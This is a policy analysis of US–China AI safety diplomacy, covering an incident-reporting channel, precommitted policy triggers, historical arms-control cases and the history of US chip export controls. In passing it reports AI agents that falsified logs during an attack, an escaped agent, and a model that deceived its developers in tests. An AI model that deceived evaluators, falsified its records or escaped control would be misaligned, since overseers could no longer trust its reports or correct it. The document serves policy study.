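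Some Chinese experts want to discuss chip exports separately from AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in May that this might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference in September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

Sceptics in Washington think China would use an agreement to catch up. David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and said of its promises that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In its strongest form, the view is that talks only buy China time, because Washington hesitates to add controls while they continue. Trump gave this some support when he suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid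 a row with Beijing. But Washington imposed the 16 November chip rule days before a summit, which counts against this view.

Beijing could make a similar accusation, because the country in front benefits from talks that preserve the current order.

The worry about buying time is much more serious for a pause than for an incident channel. The United States could lose its lead if China secretly broke a pause, but China's failure to report an accident would leave the United States roughly where it was before the channel existed, provided it had not stopped looking for accidents itself.

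Planners can test whether either government is stalling by watching for steps that require some sacrifice, such as appointing technical staff, requiring companies to report accidents and, above all, disclosing an embarrassing incident before the other side discovers it. The present evidence on China is mixed. Concordia AI, a research group that tracks AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the country's ten leading developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year.

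### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The governments have not publicly settled which incidents they must report, and experts who spoke to VOA suggested different rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

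The incidents of 2026 show how much the choice matters. Triolo's rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the breach of the Australian portal, because that happened in a third country. A rule based on serious harm might have covered neither. Either rule could miss a model that deceived its developers during tests without damaging anything, although that might be the most useful warning. Sisson's first category would include it, but without a threshold, the governments might have to report every odd laboratory result.

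Even a clear rule would depend on companies reporting incidents to their governments. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States still has no such federal law, so Washington might learn of an accident from the press and have little to tell Beijing.

The governments also need to decide who answers the call, how soon a report is due and how much technical detail it must contain. Explaining exactly how an agent escaped would help the other country defend itself, but it might reveal a software flaw that spies could use. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Sisson wants any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly, so officials would need to know in advance when to skip the usual steps.

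The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is just as loose. Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a human could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an army could comply while letting AI choose thousands of targets.

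AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account of the Shenzhen trip mentions the military understanding but no separate dialogue session, which was due by November. Repeated missed dates would be an early sign that the dialogue is heading for the same outcome as the Geneva talks.

### Preparing before the next event

Asia Society argues that agreement between leaders produces "a channel, not a process" when the agencies underneath can't act on it. In both countries, the ability to test advanced models lies with people who have little authority, not with the officials in charge. Bessent has the president's trust but a small staff. CAISI has the most expertise in the US government, but it cannot stop a release, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

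China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The foreign ministry can represent China in talks, but it cannot direct the security services, the planning agencies or the army. If an American official called about an escaped AI agent, a Chinese diplomat might have to ask several other bodies before saying anything useful. Each government could begin to fix this without the other's consent by naming a technical contact with direct access to senior officials.

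The Asia Society thinks the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither country wants knowledge of these weapons to spread. The US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. Cyberattacks are more urgent but harder to discuss candidly, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

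Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress recommended five deliverables: an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing frontier development, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The agreed incident channel resembles the red phone. The dialogue partly fills the role of the working group, though the governments did not commit to discussing a slowdown. The readouts contain parallel language about risk, but no definition of a genuine security threat and no commitment to publish research on controlling AI.

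Publishing control research is the easiest of the missing steps for Washington to begin alone. The think tank argues that the United States would benefit even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would be less likely to cause harm abroad. Officials would still have to screen the research before publishing it.

Other proposals concern how the governments should talk. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he wrote with the help of an AI model, calls for quarterly meetings in a neutral country and permanent working groups. Regular meetings would let technical staff get to know their counterparts before an emergency. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Sam Bresnick of CSET likewise thinks a realistic first aim is to discuss how each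 country sees the risks and can address them within its own system.

Salib would instead tie AI safety to the wider economic contest, with the United States ready to threaten severe trade restrictions if China refused a deal to slow AI development. The threat might give Beijing a stronger reason to agree, but it would also confirm Chinese fears that safety is a pretext for containment. A tariff dispute could then shut down the emergency channel that officials would need in an accident. Keeping that channel separate and using economic pressure only to seek a deal on slowing development would reduce this risk, though Beijing might not accept the distinction.

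Some preparation makes sense even for officials who expect no deal. A RAND paper of May 2026, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), starts from the premise that keeping options open for later engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Early work on verification could also keep options open. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

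An easy first step would be a joint exercise based on the Hugging Face attack. American officials could brief their Chinese counterparts on what happened, as the Center for American Progress suggests, and both sides could then rehearse the first six hours of their response as if the victim had been a Chinese hospital. They would quickly learn who was missing from the call, what each side refused to disclose, and which facts the other needed before it would believe the attack was an accident.

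## Triggers fixed in advance or decisions made at the time

Officials can learn what has happened through an incident channel, but the channel doesn't determine how they should respond. A government can fix its response in advance with a precommitted trigger, or leave the decision to whoever is in office at the time.

### The case for fixing the response

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how a government can do badly by making the best decision at every moment. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once people have built there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People build because they expect this protection. The government would have done better to forbid building from the start.

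Threats between governments have the same weakness. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to limit AI training runs, and Washington threatens to end all chip sales if Beijing breaks the limit. After a violation, ending sales would cost American companies money and would not make the new model disappear. Beijing can predict that Washington might settle for a protest instead.

In an invented example, Beijing gains 4 by breaking the limit and loses 8 if Washington responds. American monitors raise an alarm 70 per cent of the time after a violation and 10 per cent of the time without one. Because Beijing could be punished for a false alarm even if it obeyed, cheating adds only 60 percentage points to the risk. If Washington always responds to an alarm, that is an expected loss of 4.8, which is enough to deter Beijing. If Beijing expects a response to fewer than five alarms in six, the expected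 loss falls below 4 and Beijing gains by cheating.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to back down. He later added that a threat needs an assurance, because a rival has no reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. A written trigger could therefore reassure Beijing as well as deter it, but only if Washington did not keep adding restrictions for other reasons.

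Deciding the response in advance also saves time, because officials can argue about costs and legal powers before the event and then only need to establish whether it happened.

### The case for deciding later

Planners may tie a trigger to the wrong quantity. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A trigger based on the size of AI training runs could similarly miss progress that comes from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

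A rival that knows where a trigger is set can stop just short of it. Schelling compared this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth arguing over. Splitting a large training run into smaller ones to stay under a threshold is the same tactic.

A known trigger can also tempt someone to set it off. If an AI-enabled attack on a power grid automatically ended all US–China talks, a third country or criminal group that wanted the talks to fail could end them by carrying out such an attack.

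Automatic responses are most dangerous in a crisis. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports experts' warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University fears that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. An automatic penalty during such a crisis would take away another chance for officials to notice a mistake.

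Automatic penalties would also do little against hidden programmes. If concealment cut the chance of an alarm from 70 to 20 per cent in the earlier example, cheating would add only 10 percentage points to Beijing's risk of being penalised. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to exceed 40 rather than 8. Few threats that large are believable, and one false alarm would do enormous harm.

### NATO's double-track decision

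In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to place 572 American missiles in five European countries, starting in late 1983. In the meantime, the United States would offer to negotiate limits with Moscow, and NATO would reconsider the number of missiles in light of the results.

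The talks opened in 1981 but produced no agreement in time. The first missiles arrived in November 1983 despite huge protests, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

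The decision made deployment the default if Moscow did nothing, and NATO stated what the Soviet Union could do to change the outcome. Member states still had some discretion. The Netherlands put off its own decision until 1985 and never received its missiles.

The treaty came four years after deployment began and under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to cut the cost of the arms race, so the threat alone did not produce it. The case shows that an alliance can carry out a conditional threat and still reach a deal, but it is weaker evidence that the threat caused the deal.

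NATO's timetable was possible because the American missiles would not be ready until 1983 anyway, and each side could count most of the other's launchers. Four years is a long time in AI, but Washington could use the same design with a shorter deadline. For example, it could announce that new limits on chipmaking equipment would begin in 12 months unless the two countries had agreed on a way to verify large training runs.

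### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted United Nations sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If a participant notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return, or "snap back", after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions returning, as they normally can with new sanctions.

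Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Washington tried to start the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that the United States had lost the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to start it, seven weeks before the power to use it expired. They offered to delay the snapback by up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned in late September.

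The consequence was automatic once the process began, but the decision to begin it took years. The expiry date seems to have forced that decision, because the Europeans would otherwise have lost their leverage for good. Once they had acted, Russia and China could not stop the legal process, though they rejected its validity. The procedure worked, but it failed to achieve its purpose because Iran did not return to compliance.

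International inspectors had measured Iran's uranium enrichment for years, but nobody has comparable access to American or Chinese AI laboratories. A group of powers could also impose sanctions on Iran with limited fear of retaliation, whereas China could answer an American snapback by restoring its ban on mineral exports. The reversed default transfers best to the US–China case. A joint agreement could let either country suspend its own restraint after a set period unless both agreed to continue.

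### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used in Syria would change his calculus. He did not define the amount or name the response. Reports of small attacks followed. In June 2013 his administration concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and the administration responded by increasing its support for the opposition.

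On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. The Syrian and Russian governments blamed the rebels, who had a motive to draw the United States into the war. Britain's Parliament voted against joining a military response. Obama said he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first, and his request met strong opposition. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 the 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared were out of the country. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

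Supporters of fixed triggers think the threat lost its force because the president had not decided what it meant. Supporters of discretion can point out that air strikes could not safely have destroyed the stockpile, so an automatic strike would probably have removed fewer weapons than the deal did. But Syria agreed to the deal under threat of attack, so discretion worked partly because the commitment still had some force.

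The clearest mistake was failing to prepare. Obama had a year between drawing the red line and the Ghouta attack to define a violation, consult allies and find out what Congress would approve. An American official who called the theft of model weights a red line would face the same questions.

Evidence about AI may also be harder to obtain than evidence of a chemical attack. United Nations inspectors used soil, blood and rocket fragments to confirm within four weeks that sarin had been used. After an attack by an AI agent, investigators might have only logs of the kind that the Hugging Face agents falsified.

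### If-then commitments and Anthropic's pledge

In AI, precommitted triggers are usually called if-then commitments, after Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. Anthropic had already adopted such a policy in September 2023. Like a Dutch tipping point, an if-then commitment lets people agree on a response without agreeing on dates.

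In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with promises of safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

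Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without firm thresholds, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and in 2023 the most predictable harm was losing ground to competitors. As in Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem, Anthropic made a promise, its incentives changed, and nothing stopped it from rewriting the promise.

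Even so, Anthropic had serious reasons for not keeping its pledge. The pledge assumed, without saying so, that competitors or governments would adopt similar rules. When they did not, keeping it might have let a less careful company take the lead. Companies can also pause without committing in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, but those pauses were short and came after the damage that an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent.

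A government considering a similar trigger could avoid two of these weaknesses by writing the trigger into law, which is harder to change than company policy, and by making its own restraint depend on its rival's.

Dario Amodei's proposals of September 2026 address the difficulty of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (2026), an independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory with an employee's access, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists some of the same dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is guidance and does not give outside evaluators a legal right to remain inside a laboratory. The two countries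 could therefore agree on many of the triggers well before they agreed on how to respond to them.

### Liu Chong's graded levels

Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In late September 2026 he proposed that the United States and China adjust their responses as the risk changes, rather than set an abstract red line. He argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, according to Newspim, a South Korean news agency citing the *South China Morning Post*.

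Liu wants Washington and Beijing to begin by agreeing on how much autonomy is dangerous, what model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should slow or halt training. Neither would have to share model parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy. He thinks this minimal arrangement should survive even if competition gets worse. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed.

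Graded levels still need thresholds, because someone has to decide when level two becomes level three, but each threshold matters less. If level two requires only extra testing and a call to the other government, a false alarm does little harm and neither side gains much by stopping just short of the threshold. The halt in training would come at a higher level, after both sides had practised the smaller steps.

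The weakness of Liu's levels is that officials may never move between them. The United States had a five-colour terrorism alert from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours. In an AI scheme the level could instead stay too low. Raising it would slow each government's own companies, so each could insist that the risk had not yet risen. The levels would need measurable boundaries and a deadline for deciding, which would bring back some of the fixed rules Liu wants to avoid.

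His proposal also differs considerably from Chinese policy. About two weeks earlier, after the minister of state security published an essay on six AI risks, Rao (2026) wrote about China's refusal to slow down in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Agreeing on conditions for a future slowdown would be easier for Beijing than slowing down now, but the agreement would have little effect if those conditions were never met.

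Some Chinese experts do not share Liu's doubts about red lines. Li Yan, head of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, writes in HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, that a multilateral framework should cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines. Jiang wants explicit lines that forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Tsinghua CISS already describes the 2024 Biden–Xi understanding on human control of nuclear weapons as a clear red line.

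These positions are compatible. A government can ban letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon because that is a distinct act, although Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the countries cannot use the same words for different practices. Dangerous autonomy increases by degrees, so graded levels suit it better than a ban.

### Partly automatic designs

The Bank of England follows a rule that could be adapted for slow trends. If inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do. The rule leaves interest rates to the Bank's judgement but prevents it from ignoring the miss. The United States could apply a similar rule to the gap between American and Chinese AI models. If the gap fell below an agreed figure in two consecutive rounds of private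 tests, a policy prepared for the likely cause would take effect after 60 days unless the president told Congress in writing why it should not.

An automatic review is weaker because a government can hold it and then do nothing. But it is more suitable when the cause is unclear or the possible responses conflict, as with a sharp acceleration in AI research. A review could also keep the measures up to date. China-US Focus published a proposal for a joint committee of officials and outside experts to regularly revise a list of dangerous behaviours and the tests for them.

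Sudden events leave no time for a review, so governments should automate only the steps that would do little harm after a false alarm. Each government could commit to calling the other within an hour, preserving its logs and shutting down the AI agents involved. Leaders would decide later who was to blame and whether to retaliate.

Because a hidden programme may not set off any alarm, a mutual limit needs a safeguard that works without one, such as an expiry date. The limit could lapse every year unless inspectors had received the access both sides had promised. A government that hid a site would then at least have to keep opening its declared sites to keep the limit in force. This would not expose a well-hidden programme. The limit might also lapse over a minor dispute about access, so each side would want a short grace period.

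Reciprocal steps let both governments start without years of treaty negotiation. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. But there was no system for verifying the cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share. Governments should therefore reserve such steps for actions they can observe, or where misjudging the other side's compliance would do little harm. These could include publishing research on controlling AI, but not secretly promising to stop training.

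| Design | Slow trend | Sudden event | Hidden programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic response | Risky if the measure is wrong | Only for harmless first steps | Poor, because alarms are rare and uncertain |
| Automatic review | Good when the cause is unclear | Too slow at first, useful afterwards | Useful once there is some evidence |
| Default that leaders must explain rejecting | Best | Good for temporary precautions | Good for requesting an inspection, poor for penalties |
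| Expiry date | Good for old rules that nobody revisits | Little use | Best, because it needs no alarm |
| Reciprocal steps | Good when both sides can count | Good for exchanging reports | Poor |

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, reporting incidents and explaining decisions are more realistic first steps than automatic limits on training.

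### Whether the rival should know the trigger

A trigger meant to change a rival's behaviour works only if the rival knows about it. If Washington wants to deter the theft of model weights, it should tell Beijing, publicly or privately, what it would treat as theft and roughly how it would respond.

A government can keep the triggers for its own precautions secret. If Washington plans to harden its data centres once Chinese chip output reaches a certain level, telling Beijing that level would gain Washington little and would give Chinese companies a reason to hide production. Congress would still need to know the level, because officials could otherwise change it whenever it became inconvenient.

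Governments sometimes try to get both benefits by announcing a response but not the exact line that would trigger it. Suppose the rival values each unit of activity equally and knows only that the line is somewhere between 60 and 100 units, with all points equally likely. Each unit above 60 then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing the line. If the penalty outweighs the value of 40 units, the rival will stop at 60, which is better for Washington than the 99 units it might expect if it published a line at 100. If the penalty is smaller, the rival will keep going and probably cross the line.

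Blurring a trigger also weakens reassurance, because the rival can't tell which activities are safe. It suits a severe threat meant to deter something neither country wants, such as an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command systems. For chip sales or training limits, where Washington wants Chinese companies to know what they may do, a published line with small steps on either side would cause fewer mistakes.

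## US chip export rules since 2022 as adaptive policy in practice

The US government changed its chip controls on China at least a dozen times between October 2022 and November 2026. No other part of American AI policy has changed so often in public, so the chip rules are the best case for judging whether officials plan adaptively.

Frequent rule changes alone don't prove that a policy is adaptive. A government may also change a rule because companies lobbied it, a rival offered a deal or voters replaced the president. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether officials stated the assumption behind the rule, whether they said beforehand what they would watch, whether evidence prompted the change, and whether they had prepared the next step.

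### The first rule and the chips designed to pass it

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments.

A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800 and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives as 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a slower link makes a chip less useful for training. The second limit also exempted gaming cards, which are powerful but have slow links.

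A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese buyers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing power but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but its slower link made it legal to export. DeepSeek later used it to train V3.

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 appeared. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop sellers from routing chips through them.

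The main assumption stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the American armed forces. BIS also explained that it acted in 2022 without consulting widely because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, and because an interim rule let it correct unintended effects later.

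The 2023 rule also came close to creating a signpost by requiring exporters to notify BIS before selling China certain chips just below the limits, so that officials would learn of products designed to avoid them. But Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below the notification range as well. The range began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for less powerful chips, and the H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Because BIS had dropped the limit on data exchange, Nvidia could give the H20 a link of 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the 2022 rule had allowed for a powerful chip.

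In March 2024 BIS corrected errors in the 2023 rules, according to Pillsbury's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing* (2024). Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri* reports that the Commerce Department intended to keep updating the rules, but does not specify what would prompt an update.

### Memory, foundries and the Diffusion Rule

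The next large revision came on 2 December 2024, 412 days after the previous one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold low enough to cover every such product then on the market. Reuters had reported in August that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory in expectation of a ban.

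BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the purpose as impairing China's ability to produce advanced chips. This goes further than denying China American chips, and it assumes that Chinese chipmakers could not soon find memory elsewhere.

Two more rules followed in January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office, and one of them tightened checks on chip factories. Analysts had found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI chip the previous October, when Huawei had already been building up its stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the change as a response to public requests for more due diligence procedures, so readers can't learn from the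 public summary which failure the rule was meant to correct.

The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted chip exports worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close partners could buy almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy nothing, and dozens in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. A customer in the middle group could still import roughly 1,700 advanced chips (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

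Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS, now under President Trump, said it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced no replacement. BIS did warn that helping foreign data centres train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use. The replacement rule took 18 months, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares the decision to throwing out a working toaster before buying another.

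### The H20 and the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, and the government cited the risk that China might use them in a supercomputer. Restricting these chips made good technical sense because memory speed matters greatly when a reasoning model answers questions. But the restriction came 17 months after the press reported Nvidia's plans for the H20 in November 2023. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

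In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences after all. The government granted the first in August, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. The chip had not changed since April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced online that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) quotes his condition that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". The regulation followed five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review. It covers chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a limit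 on memory speed. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919.

Congress later published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips and BIS approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But the records mark large approved orders as "not shipped", as Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Shipments were still minimal in July 2026, and by November Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s to China. *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in one quarter, but that China had accounted for less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter.

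### What 12 million TPP means

Chinese companies could also rent chips. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose in the ranking of AI chip importers, according to National Law Review. BIS closed most of this gap on 16 November 2026, 37 months after issuing the rule.

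The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and multiplying that by the bit length of eight gives a TPP of 15,832. Crossing the threshold therefore takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

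These numbers are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but 757 H100s running continuously would supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours of V3's final training run in about five months. The threshold therefore permits training a model like V3 but still requires a licence for frontier-scale training.

A Chinese company could try renting 700 chips from each of ten operators. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so this would help little with a single large training run, but it might work for serving customers. The rule has a bigger gap inside the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not reach Chinese companies that rent them.

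The rule sets a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which brings the number of countries under such requirements to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights.

The Nvidia scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, said the scandal had driven the rule. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting it by August. Nvidia had acted sooner. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that in July the company cut off about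 half of its Asian buyers and told data centres to earn most of their business from non-Chinese companies.

### Scoring the revisions

The grades below are judgements. The second column counts the days since the previous entry.

| Change | Days | Assumption stated | Signpost named beforehand | Evidence prompted it | Next step prepared | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule, October 2022 | – | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | New policy |
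| Density limit, October 2023 | 375 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Learning |
| Memory, December 2024 | 412 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Learning |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 42 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Learning, hurried by a change of president |
| H20 licence, April 2025 | 86 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Learning |
| Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | 34 | Partly | No | No | No | Change of president |
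| H20 allowed, July 2025 | 62 | Partly | No | No | No | Bargaining |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | 147 | Partly | No | No | No | Bargaining |
| Overseas data centres, November 2026 | 343 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Learning, hurried by scandal |

Officials usually explained their beliefs but never said in advance which observation would change their minds. The highest grade for preparation is "partly". In 2022 BIS expected to revise its rule after comments, and in 2023 it set up the notification band. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the November 2026 rule lets BIS add more countries and lists penalties, including import restrictions, for governments that tolerate evasion. The rule does not specify how much evasion would trigger the penalties.

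### Learning, bargaining and a new president

One way to recognise bargaining is to ask whether a policy change would make sense without a deal. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which stopped a listed company from buying through a subsidiary. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension would not have made sense without a deal, because the loophole was still as wide as it had been before the rule.

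The revenue shares fail this test too. If Chinese researchers could use an H200 to improve a weapon, paying Washington a quarter of the chip's price would not reduce that risk. Supporters could reply that American manufacturers needed rare-earth magnets, and that selling a mid-range chip may have been a reasonable exchange for them. Bargaining can be part of an adaptive plan if officials decide beforehand which controls they would trade and for what, but there is no public sign that they did so here.

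The decision to drop the Diffusion Rule may have partly reflected a new president's aims, and no signpost could settle whether Poland should face a chip quota. But the rule also rested on a factual belief that China would get American computing power through third countries. The new administration could have removed the quotas and kept a narrow rule on that access. It adopted one 18 months later, in November 2026, with a threshold less than half of the old yearly allowance. The evidence on rentals grew in the meantime, but most of the argument for restricting them was available at the start.

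### Adaptation or improvisation

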